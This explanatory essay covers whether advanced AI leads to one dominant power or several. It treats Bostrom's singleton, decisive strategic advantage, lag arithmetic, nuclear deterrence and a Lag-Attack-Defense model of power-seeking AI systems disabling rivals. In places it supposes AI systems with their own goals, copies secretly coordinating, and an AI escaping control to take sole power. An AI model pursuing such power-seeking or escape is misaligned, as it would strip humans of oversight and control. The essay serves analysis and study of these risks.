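# One Dominant Power or Several: How Advanced AI Could Concentrate or Divide Power

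## What "unipolar" and "multipolar" mean

Several states and companies are building increasingly capable AI systems. If AI becomes as important to power as armies and industry are now, one of these actors may end up controlling the world, or several may remain powerful, with none able to subdue the rest. Writers on AI call the first outcome unipolar and the second multipolar. Both terms come from the study of international relations, where "unipolar" describes something much milder than world domination.

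A pole is an actor strong enough that no other actor can simply dictate to it. The actor may be a state, a company, a group of people or an AI system. In a unipolar outcome, one actor ends up able to decide what happens in the world, and no rival can stop it. In a multipolar outcome, two or more poles persist, whether they trade, compete or fight. (Political scientists usually speak of "bipolarity" when there are two great powers and keep "multipolarity" for three or more. Writers on AI mostly don't bother.)

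A state can be a pole without being as powerful as the leading state. In an essay on the end of the American era, the Cato Institute objects to scholars who require a rough match. It counts a state as a pole if it has the resources, reach and political skill to affect the calculations of other leading countries in peacetime and to make a good showing against them in war. Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan qualified under this test. By the same reasoning, a country whose best AI models are a year behind the leader's is still a pole, as long as the leader cannot use its advantage to coerce it.

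How long several powers persist matters, because a world with three AI powers in one decade and a single ruler in the next was multipolar only temporarily. *Paths to singleton*, an online essay that sorts the possible results of rapid AI progress, treats this change as running in one direction. Several powers can collapse into one, but a sole power has both the motive and the means to suppress every newcomer. On that view, today's world is multipolar and possibly unstable. Sole power may be impossible or too expensive to achieve. It may be so easy that it comes about without anyone aiming at it. Or it may require extraordinary effort, in which case foresight matters a great deal, because an actor that sees the opportunity coming may spend heavily to win sole power or to keep others from winning it. The essay assumes that sole power would be permanent but does not demonstrate it, and past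 empires often broke up from the inside.

### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The domain includes everyone within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies could challenge it.

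"Agency" has a broad meaning here. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart. It could also arise without a government. Bostrom gives the example of a moral code that tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough people have adopted it and can monitor one another well enough, the holdouts find it in their own interest to join. If the code becomes universal and prescribes enough to make world society act towards common goals, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. A singleton doesn't have to interfere much in people's lives. It could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it.

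All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, which are situations such as arms races in which everyone would gain if all held back but each party has reason to press ahead. In the 2005 note, this ability follows from the definition. By the time of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), it had become part of the definition. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, summarises a singleton as a single global agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

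The terms "singleton" and "unipolar outcome" overlap but don't mean the same thing. A state that conquered the world and fell to civil war twenty years later would have produced a unipolar outcome but not a singleton, because Bostrom requires that a singleton be able to put down threats from within. The universal moral code is a singleton but not a unipolar outcome, because no state, company, person or machine is dominant.

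Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks it more likely true than not. He points to the long historical movement from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. He also points to technologies such as surveillance and reliable lie detection that would make central control easier, though he says cryptography may make it harder. Because "singleton" is defined so broadly and the hypothesis has no date attached, a world federation formed by consent in five hundred years would confirm it. Someone can accept the hypothesis and still think it unlikely that the first company to build a superintelligent machine will rule the planet. That narrower claim depends on whether a project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other means large enough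 for complete world domination.

### Three cases

Political scientists call an international system unipolar when one state has capabilities too great for the others to counterbalance, though not so great as to make it a world empire. The United States after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 is an example. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth) described a "one superpower world" without precedent in the modern era. *Unrest Assured* (Monteiro, 2011) reported that American spending on defence research and development alone equalled 80 per cent of China's total defence spending.

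That superiority did not bring control. Monteiro argues that a small state at odds with the only superpower has no other great power to sponsor it, so it fends for itself and tries to change the status quo in its own favour, which is likely to bring it into conflict with the superpower. The superpower must then choose between disengaging and fighting often, and either way it cannot easily use its strength to get the results it wants peacefully. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 over American objections. Russia and China kept their nuclear arsenals and did not take orders from Washington. The "unipolar" years were therefore unipolar only in the political scientists' sense. By the definitions used for AI, there were several poles throughout and nothing resembling a singleton.

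The second case is a binding world treaty with no ruler. Every state has joined, inspection and enforcement work so well that no member or outsider could get away with breaking the rules, and the members settle the major questions of taxation and territory by vote. This world is a singleton even though it has no dictator or dominant state. Real proposals are far more modest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concerns AI that could surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. An agreement confined to that purpose would solve one global coordination problem, but it would fall well short of Bostrom's two powers because its members would keep control of taxes, borders and most weapons, and could repudiate it.

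Suppose there are three rival blocs, each with its own advanced AI and a ruler whom nobody at home can remove. No bloc can dictate to the others, so the world is fully multipolar. That may be little comfort to the people in each bloc, who still live under a single power.

The problem in the third case is power concentration, which means that control over important decisions passes to fewer people or systems, within a country or across the world. If the three blocs had been democracies ten years earlier, control would have passed from millions of voters and officials to three people while the number of poles stayed at three. Power can also become less concentrated as the number of poles falls. A democratic world republic would reduce the number of poles to one, but decisions might be more widely shared than they are today. How a ruler or a company's leadership could use AI to seize power within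 a country is therefore a separate subject from the contest between countries.

### Who is doing the counting, and of what

The number of poles depends on which kind of actor one counts. Adam Segal counts states in *The AI Balance of Power* and finds an AI world that is "currently bipolar". In 2024 the United States produced forty notable AI models, China fifteen and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance of the world's clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 per cent. These figures measure AI capacity, which is only one source of power. France has a small share of the world's AI computing, but no one can simply dictate to it because it has a nuclear arsenal. Whether advanced AI would make such arsenals useless is disputed.

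Counting companies as well as states changes the number of powers, at least in America. Segal puts US private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal year 2025. He notes that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. A company may therefore already behave somewhat like a great power towards a small country, but its position towards its own government is less clear. When Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even as the American military was using Claude in its operations in Iran. Such dependence on a company's models gives it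 leverage, but a state can still close or take over a firm on its own soil. Grace lists among Bostrom's points that large powers may want to do so if they foresee very rapid AI progress. On Segal's account, the question hardly arises in China because the Communist Party commands the firms.

Small groups are easy to miss because they sit inside states and companies. Bostrom, in Grace's summary, distinguishes the size of the group that works on an AI project from the size of the group that controls it. Ten thousand engineers might build a system that five executives control. That control does not by itself make the five executives a pole. Grace observes that the United States might have dominated the world with the first atomic bombs, which the Manhattan Project built, but that any small group inside the project would have found it hard to do so. Using the bombs required crews, bases and a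 chain of command. An AI that could do the work of those people would make a small group less dependent on them.

The AI systems themselves may also be poles. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider this possibility in a paper on what they call the polarity problem. They assume that there is at least one artificial general intelligence that plans strategically and seeks power, and ask how likely it is that a single such system ends up shaping the future. Their question is narrower than the one about states and companies because it supposes AI systems that act for themselves. A world without such systems could still fall under one government's control.

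Even at this level, counting programs is not enough. Grace points out that the copies of one AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone dominance, because different parties control the copies. She adds that this is what usually happens with a new technology. *Paths to singleton*, by contrast, makes the simplifying assumption that agents with the same goals coordinate well enough to be treated as a single agent. The two positions are compatible, because the number of poles depends on what the copies are working towards. If a company licenses the same model to the US and Chinese governments, and each copy serves its licensee, there are two poles despite the single program and supplier. If all the copies secretly pursue a shared goal of their own instead, there may be only one pole.

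### Intelligence explosion, alignment and the offence-defence balance

Much of the argument about which outcome is more likely depends on how fast AI could improve. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom *Paths to singleton* quotes, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any very fast progress that results from AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The faster AI improves, the larger the lead in capability that a given lead in time produces. Suppose a single number could measure capability, and a follower is three months behind the leader. The leader is about 19 per cent more capable if capability doubles every year,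 but about ninety times as capable if it doubles every two weeks. Chip shortages or the length of training runs could prevent the doubling time from getting that short.

Alignment concerns what an AI system is trying to do. An aligned AI has goals that fit those of the people it is meant to serve. If a dominant system reliably serves a company's directors, the directors are the dominant power, but if it pursues goals of its own, the system itself is. Those served need not be good people, so an AI could be perfectly aligned with a tyrant. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead call an AI aligned if its values match humanity's, and ask what happens if each new system has a ten per cent chance of being aligned. With a single dominant AI, humanity has a ten per cent chance that it is aligned. With a thousand AIs, about a hundred would be aligned and nine hundred would not. This comparison assumes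 that each system's alignment is roughly independent of the others'. If developers all train their systems by similar methods, the systems may well turn out aligned or misaligned together, and humanity's odds would then be closer to those with a single AI.

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with how easy it is to defend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain it with a computer network that has a hundred hidden flaws, all equally easy to find. Suppose the attacker has the resources to find one flaw, and the defender has the resources to find and repair one. The defender is safe only if both find the same flaw, a chance of one in a hundred. But if the defender can repair nearly all the flaws, the attacker has little left to exploit. The balance can therefore shift from offence to defence as both sides' resources grow, an effect they take from Garfinkel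 and Dafoe (2019). If attacking is easy, a modest lead may be enough to disable every rival. A power that has fallen behind can still hold out if defending is easy, so several poles may last for a long time despite large differences in the quality of their AI.

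## When a lead becomes dominance

Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean the ability to dominate the world, whether or not an actor ever tries to. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might be too weak for that today. Dominating a country may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it. Russia could destroy most large American cities, but it can't govern the United States or make American companies stop building AI.

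It is hard to say in advance what would count as controlling the world. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* therefore proposes a more concrete test: whether an actor can, on its own, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than it has while continuing its own development. Pimpale thinks an actor that could do this permanently would eventually dominate.

The argument that a leading AI project could reach this position has five premises.

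1. One project, run by a company, a state or an alliance, is ahead of the others.
2. Its AI systems do the research that improves AI, and this widens its lead.
3. It can convert better AI into military, economic or political power.
4. It does so before its rivals catch up or stop it.
5. It chooses to use that power to dominate.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this outlook the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. They find much of it in the writings of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) found many readers in American policy circles.

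The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 33 per cent. At 60 per cent each, the conclusion gets about 8 per cent. So a person can find every step more likely than not and still think dominance unlikely. But a single development could make several premises more likely at once. If AI research suddenly became much faster, the leader would pull further ahead and its rivals would also have less time to respond.

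### How large leads are now

At present, AI leaders rarely stay ahead for long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, counted 17 changes in the top position from February 2024 through June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Open models also limit how far ahead the leader can get, because anyone can download them and run them with enough chips. A rival that has the chips but weak researchers is therefore never further behind than the best open model.

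Leads in AI may be short. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, draw on Brundage and Werner, who point out that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward costs more than catching up with it. A follower can also train its own model on the answers that the leader's model gives to paying customers, a technique called distillation.

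None of this shows what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. The present figures come from a market in which companies release their best models quickly to win customers. A company with an automated research staff might earn more, or gain more power, by keeping its best system to itself. Its competitors could then neither distil that system nor see how good it was. The figures also concern individual models. When first place passes from one American company to another, the American lead over China stays the same, and the American government would start with that lead if it merged its companies' projects.

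### The arithmetic of a lag

If a follower is L months behind on the same path and capability doubles every D months, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable. With a four-month lag, the leader is about 1.26 times as capable if capability doubles yearly and 16 times as capable if it doubles monthly.

Fast growth alone doesn't increase the ratio between leader and follower. If both sides double every month, a leader that is 16 times ahead now will still be 16 times ahead in a year. Amadori and colleagues say that when progress compounds, any gap "could only grow over time", which is true of the absolute gap but not of the ratio if both sides grow at the same steady rate. A small proportional lead becomes a large one only if the growth rate rises or something holds the follower back.

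Suppose the leader's capability starts at 1 and doubles faster each time, first in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on. The follower goes through the same stages four months later.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader divided by follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 21 | 8 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 23.25 | 32 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| 23.6 | 64 | 5.8 | 11 |

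The follower makes no mistakes and never falls more than four months behind, yet by the end the leader is eleven times as capable. This pattern would have to break before month 24, when capability would otherwise become infinite. How high capability gets before the break strongly affects whether the leader could dominate.

A leader can also increase the ratio by slowing its rivals. It might buy up scarce chips, hire away their researchers, or lobby for regulations that smaller competitors can't afford to meet.

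### Would automated research accelerate?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and they estimated that the total cognitive labour of AI systems was growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Each year, developers were using about 4.5 times as much computing power to train the most notable models, better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about three, and improvements made after the main training run were adding roughly another factor of three. Once AI labour rivals human labour in quantity, the growth of total research effort jumps to something like the AI rate.

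Their estimate concerns the whole world's research. Whether one project extends its lead over another depends on how quickly AI improvements become harder to find. In a simple model, an AI system's research output is proportional to its capability, and each doubling of capability requires k times as much research as the previous one. After each doubling the system works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes k/2 times as long. If k is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the table. If k is 2, growth is exponential and the ratio between leader and follower stays constant. If k is 3, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, so the capability ratio produced by a four-month lag shrinks over time. The AI improves itself in all three cases, but the leader's proportional advantage increases only in the first.

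Some evidence suggests that k is fairly high. Developers have to multiply their training resources for each further equal reduction in a model's error. Algorithms seem to have improved at a roughly constant yearly rate even as the number of researchers and their budgets rose steeply, which suggests that each improvement takes more work than the last. But chip performance grew exponentially for decades, apparently without the industry's workforce growing as fast. All of this evidence comes from research by people, or by people and AI together, because nobody has yet run a fully automated laboratory.

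The time needed to train a model also limits how far a leader can pull ahead. If training a successor takes three to six months, a leader four months ahead can train at most one before the follower reaches the leader's starting point. Even an AI with brilliant ideas must wait for the training run to finish. The limit is looser for improvements that don't require a new training run, such as better software around the model or a system that learns while it works, though it isn't clear how much these could add.

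### Slow progress and the two cars

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that a project could gain a decisive advantage without an explosion lasting days or weeks. He considered a slower case in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought a thirty-year technological lead would have been enough to dominate during and after the original revolution, so the equivalent lead with AI would be between about four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common, so a project that started with one and kept it for a few years might be able to take over.

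In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he later withdrew the part about keeping the lead, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. His analogy is two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach the motorway. If 90 per cent of the acceleration comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars, the distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

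The wind represents discoveries available to everyone. If the leading project makes only a tenth of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, that same research moves the follower forward almost as fast as the leader. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead would then be almost as hard as stretching one to thirty years during the twentieth century. The table above leaves out shared discoveries because it assumes that each side speeds up entirely by its own efforts.

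The part of Kokotajlo's argument that survives depends on secrecy. He still thinks that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably have enough to become dominant. He also expects spying and leaks to speed up less than AI research does. During the Industrial Revolution, spies had decades to steal from a whole economy, whereas an AI company might need to guard its ideas for only a year or two. He is unsure whether this would outweigh the common wind. The share of progress made in secret may therefore matter more than the leader's position on any public ranking.

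Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any particular level of AI gives its owner power over everyone one level below. In their example, a project at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. To dominate, the leader would need to stay well ahead through many small steps.

### From capability to power

According to Amadori and colleagues, proponents of the dominance doctrine expect a project that gets far ahead to build cyberweapons that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, swarms of autonomous drones, new weapons of mass destruction, and defences against existing ones. They also expect it to build automated factories that can produce all of this in enormous quantities.

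Physical goods take longer to produce than to design. A drone factory, for example, needs metal, power, machine tools and permits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. Military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect progress to speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less where researchers must wait for expensive experiments.

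Given more time, an actor could outgrow the others. A small project on its own has almost no hope of doing this. If it spent a billion dollars a year, it would have to become about a hundred thousand times as productive to match a world economy of roughly a hundred trillion dollars. A large country starts much closer. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would produce more than the rest of the world combined within five years and ten times as much in about fifteen. It would have to keep its methods from spreading throughout that time, even while trading with the slower-growing countries. Still, the calculation explains why some people who doubt that a company could take over the world take the possibility seriously for a major state. Kokotajlo replies that a company needn't fight its government, because it might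 gain control of it through AI-assisted lobbying and activism.

### Nuclear weapons

The political scientist James Fearon thinks economic and technological superiority would not be enough to dominate a country with nuclear weapons. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that nuclear weapons broke the connection between a state's size and its safety, because a state that has them can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's, and a minuscule economy, but its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. The interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* makes the same argument about Russia, on which the United States still can't impose its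 will despite being fifteen times as wealthy.

To escape this constraint, the leader would have to destroy a rival's weapons before the rival could fire them, or intercept nearly everything the rival fired. A disarming strike would mean finding and destroying submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Fearon observes that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Even an extremely capable AI would have no data to estimate the chance of success, and the attacker could lose several cities if the strike failed.

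The rival could also make the task harder. It could build decoys and disconnect its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. If AI let the enemy find missile submarines at sea, the rival could move them into large lakes such as Baikal or Superior, out of reach of the forces hunting them. A commander could choose among plans by tossing a coin in private, and no amount of intelligence would let an adversary predict the result.

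Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects robot factories to turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon replies that missiles are only one means of delivery. If smugglers can get huge quantities of drugs into a country, a desperate state might smuggle in small nuclear bombs the same way. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

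Countermeasures take time, though. Fearon accepts that their speed and effectiveness would depend on politics and organisation, and that AI could make a first strike more promising until the other side changed its forces. A state that starts hiding its submarines only after the leader has learned to find them may be too late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about this, suggesting that AI-based intelligence could locate warheads and submarines, and that autonomous weapons could disable command systems. Fearon also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, though he regards near-universal mind control as fanciful.

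His case is strongest against conquest. It is less clear that nuclear weapons would protect a rival's AI programme. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more has an advantage. A government facing invasion would accept a very high risk. It might accept as much to keep its data centres running if it believed that losing them meant losing its independence in five years. But if it regarded AI as one industry among several, the leader might be able to close the data centres down without threatening the capital, and would then pass Pimpale's test.

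Most countries have no nuclear weapons. A leader might dominate many of those that lack a nuclear-armed protector and still be unable to dictate to China, Russia or the United States. That world would be very unequal but still multipolar.

### Whether rivals would have time

The leader also has to turn its advantage into power before others copy its work or attack it. Theft is the easiest way to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security, on which a company at the top level could withstand the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. In 2025 they put AI companies at level two or three and judged that no quick fix would raise them to level four or five. A state that steals a model's weights gains years of work at once, if it has the chips and skill to run and improve the model.

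A stolen model goes out of date, however. If the leader's capability doubles every month, a copy that takes three months to steal and install is one-eighth as capable as the leader's current system. A thief would have to steal repeatedly to keep up, and the leader could use its AI to find and fix the security flaws the thief used. Theft therefore works best when progress is slow, which is also when the leader gains the least from being ahead.

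Rivals who can't steal the system might sabotage it or bomb the data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect strong incentives for both if a decisive advantage looks imminent, and note that no project can currently rule out such attacks. The leader would have to hide its progress, defend the facilities or finish very quickly.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion raises the chance that people lose control of the AI, and a state that loses control of its AI doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage. Governments therefore have good reason not to count on victory, but this risk is a much weaker reason to expect several powers, because the escaped AI might itself end up in sole control.

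### Whether the leader would use its power

Some governments, such as the United States during its atomic monopoly after 1945, have had enormous military superiority without trying to conquer everyone. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributes this restraint to features of human decision-making that an AI might not share.

People usually value each additional gain less the more they have. The president of a rich and secure country has little reason to risk it for an even chance of controlling the world. An AI that valued every additional unit of resources equally might take that risk. People also follow rules, such as a rule against starting wars, even when breaking them seems advantageous, and they are often too unsure of the outcome to act.

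Human organisations also have trouble conspiring. Generals and ministers planning to seize the world would have to trust one another not to keep power for themselves, while copies of an AI that share the same goals might have no such worry. Finally, conquest has usually been expensive and bloody. With a large enough advantage, it might take little money and few lives, which would weaken the restraint on human leaders as well as on AIs.

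These reasons apply most clearly to an AI acting on its own goals. An AI aligned with a government may adopt that government's scruples as well as its ambitions. An AI also might not be confident of success, since Fearon's point about untestable operations applies to it as much as to a human general.

Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it, whereas Pimpale includes plausible political will in the definition. For example, a terrorist group might use an engineered disease that would kill 99 per cent of humanity and spare a chosen few who were immune, but a democracy would not. On Pimpale's definition, the disease therefore gives a decisive advantage only to the terrorists.

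A leader might also get its way without an attack. Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, wants the United States to wait until its victory is clear and then offer China a deal in which China accepts limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for non-interference and a share of the benefits. This works only if the leader can show its strength without losing it. Pimpale distinguishes weapons that remain useful once everyone knows about them, such as nuclear missiles, from weapons that work only while they are secret. A government can make threats with the first kind, but an AI company can't make threats with a hidden drone swarm, because its own government would seize the drones as soon as it learned of them. The company would have to use the drones or give up its advantage.

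## A model of attack, defence and delay

A leader that wants to dominate has to finish its attack before its rivals are ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their simple model of this contest the Lag-Attack-Defense model. It has two players, both power-seeking AI systems. The first to appear has a reason to disable the second before it can interfere, and the second has a reason to protect itself. Whether both survive depends on how long each step takes.

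Their paper, *The Polarity Problem*, seems to exist only as a draft. The Center for AI Safety's profile page, *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*, lists it without a journal but lists another paper by the same two philosophers as published in *AI & Society*. No later version appears to have changed the model.

### Four durations

- **Takeoff time (TT)** runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it acts autonomously on its goals and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
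- **Lag time (LT)** is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- **Attack time (AT)** is how long a system needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time (DT)** is how long a system needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out a defence.

In this model, an "attack" is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place, and a completed defence stops every attack.

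Count the days from the start of the leader's takeoff. The leader finishes takeoff on day TT and completes its attack on day TT + AT. The follower starts takeoff on day LT, finishes it on day LT + TT, and completes its defence on day LT + TT + DT. So the leader wins if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT.

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels:

AT < LT + DT.

With a takeoff of 90 days, a lag of 20, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 15, the leader's attack comes on day 120, five days before the follower's defence would be ready. If takeoff lasts only 10 days, the attack comes on day 40 and the defence would be ready on day 45, so the leader again wins by five days. A follower that can defend as fast as the leader can attack still loses, because it starts late. To survive in this example, the follower would need a defence that takes less than ten days.

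Because of this cancellation, the model's conclusion differs from Bostrom's. He imagined a project with a six-month lead whose AI takes nine months to reach the point where progress speeds up, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader gets there three months before the follower's progress speeds up, and Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. In the model, only the six-month lag matters, because the relative capability of the two systems does not affect whether an attack succeeds.

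Fast progress can still help the leader by another route. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which AT is 100, DT is 50 and LT is 51, so the leader just wins, 100 against 101. If a shortage of resources makes attack and defence each take half as long again, the leader needs 150 and the follower is ready at 126. The same arithmetic works in reverse. If better AI makes attack and defence ten times as fast, the leader needs 10 and the follower is ready only at 56. The faster both sides can act, the more the lag matters. (The example also assumes that a shortage leaves the lag unchanged. A chip shortage that mainly hurt the follower would lengthen it.)

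### From durations to probabilities

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show two ways of working with guesses. The simpler one requires only ranking the three durations by length. If the lag alone is longer than the attack time, the leader wins before the follower finishes takeoff. If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins however short the lag is. In their example, someone expects a lag of months, an attack time of days, and a defence time about half as long as the attack time.

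| Order, longest first | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LT > AT > DT | 0.70 | Leader wins |
| LT > DT > AT | 0.20 | Leader wins |
| DT > AT > LT | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| DT > LT > AT | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| AT > LT > DT | 0.04 | Depends on exact values |
| AT > DT > LT | 0.04 | Depends on exact values |

The probabilities in the first four rows add up to 0.92. The probability of a unipolar outcome is at least that high, because the leader may also win in the last two rows. An attack time of 10 days is shorter than a lag of 6 days plus a defence time of 5 (11 days in total), but longer than the total of 8 days if the lag is only 3.

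The other method gives each duration a probability distribution. In one example, all three are normally distributed. The lag has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, the attack time a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 3, and the defence time a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The leader wins if LT + DT − AT is above zero. This quantity has a mean of 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. If the three durations are independent, its variance is 9 + 1 + 9 = 19, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.36. Zero is therefore 12 / 4.36 ≈ 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is about 0.003.

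That figure depends heavily on the narrow distributions. If the means stayed the same but each standard deviation were half its mean, the leader's chance would be about 24 per cent. Even that spread may be too narrow, because nobody knows much about how long an AI would need to disable a rival.

### Is attack quicker than defence?

Political scientists often measure the offence-defence balance by cost. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces. The Lag-Attack-Defense model measures the balance in time, which can give a different result. For example, a defence that costs a tenth as much as the attack is useless if it takes a year to install and the attack comes in a month.

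Either way, the balance can shift towards defence as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found this pattern in simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. At low levels, though, extra investment helps the attacker. In the earlier example of a network with a hundred hidden flaws, suppose the attacker and defender search independently. If each finds ten flaws, the attacker can expect about nine that the defender has missed. If each finds fifty, the attacker can expect twenty-five. The number falls back to nine if each finds ninety, and to about one if each finds ninety-nine.

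The defender benefits only if it also reaches the high level. If the leader's AI finds ninety-nine flaws and the follower's older system finds fifty, about fifty remain open to attack. A lag can therefore leave the attacker with the advantage even when equal investment would favour the defender.

AI systems already speed up both sides of this search. They can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks, and defenders use them to find the same flaws and write repairs. Installing the repairs is slower, because the operators of hospitals, factories and power grids have to test them first and often can't switch their machines off. This delay probably favours attackers of large, old networks for now. A company that runs a few modern data centres can react faster.

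Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use cybersecurity research to argue, provisionally, that defence will probably take longer than attack. But an attack, as they define it, requires much more than breaking into a network. A rival with backups, spare chips and its staff intact might be running again within weeks. To disable it permanently, the leader might need weapons or control of the rival's buildings, which take longer to get than access to a network.

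They also think the lag may well exceed the attack time. More AI projects would shorten the lag by filling the gaps between levels of capability, while sudden jumps in capability could lengthen it. With a lag of two or three months, the leader wins if a permanently disabling attack takes days, but loses easily if the attack takes two years and the follower needs six months to defend itself. When leads are as short as today's, the outcome therefore depends mainly on the attack time.

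### Would the leader attack?

So far the leader attacks automatically. In a more realistic version, it attacks only if it expects to do better than by leaving its rival alone. Let V be the value it places on victory, F the value of a failed attack, N the value of not attacking, and p its estimate of the chance of success, which includes the chance that the follower never tries to defend itself. It attacks if

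p × V + (1 − p) × F > N, or equivalently p > (N − F) / (V − F).

If V is 100, N is 60 and F is 0, the leader attacks when it thinks its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If failure is so bad that F is −900, the chance must be above 96 per cent, so the leader in the earlier example, with a 92 per cent chance, would not attack. If failure leaves the leader no worse off than not attacking, so that F equals N, any chance of success is enough.

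A failed attack could end the leader's trade with the rival or provoke retaliation. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest making failure more damaging and reducing what the leader could gain from victory. An AI that cared little about the distant future, or whose goals could be almost fully satisfied without victory, might value not attacking (N) at 95 and a failed attack (F) at 0. It would then need a chance of victory above 95 per cent to justify attacking.

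The follower has an easier decision because preparing a defence can only improve its chance of surviving. Even a small chance of being ready in time is therefore worth a modest expense.

Letting either side attack or defend changes little, in their view. The follower's attack would succeed only if LT + AT were less than the leader's defence time, and the leader might strike first anyway, so the follower will usually defend. They rate a failed attack about as highly as a successful defence, since both leave two hostile powers facing each other, so they expect the leader to attack. This rating is hard to accept if the rival can retaliate, because a leader that loses several cities after a failed attack is much worse off than one that spent the money on defences.

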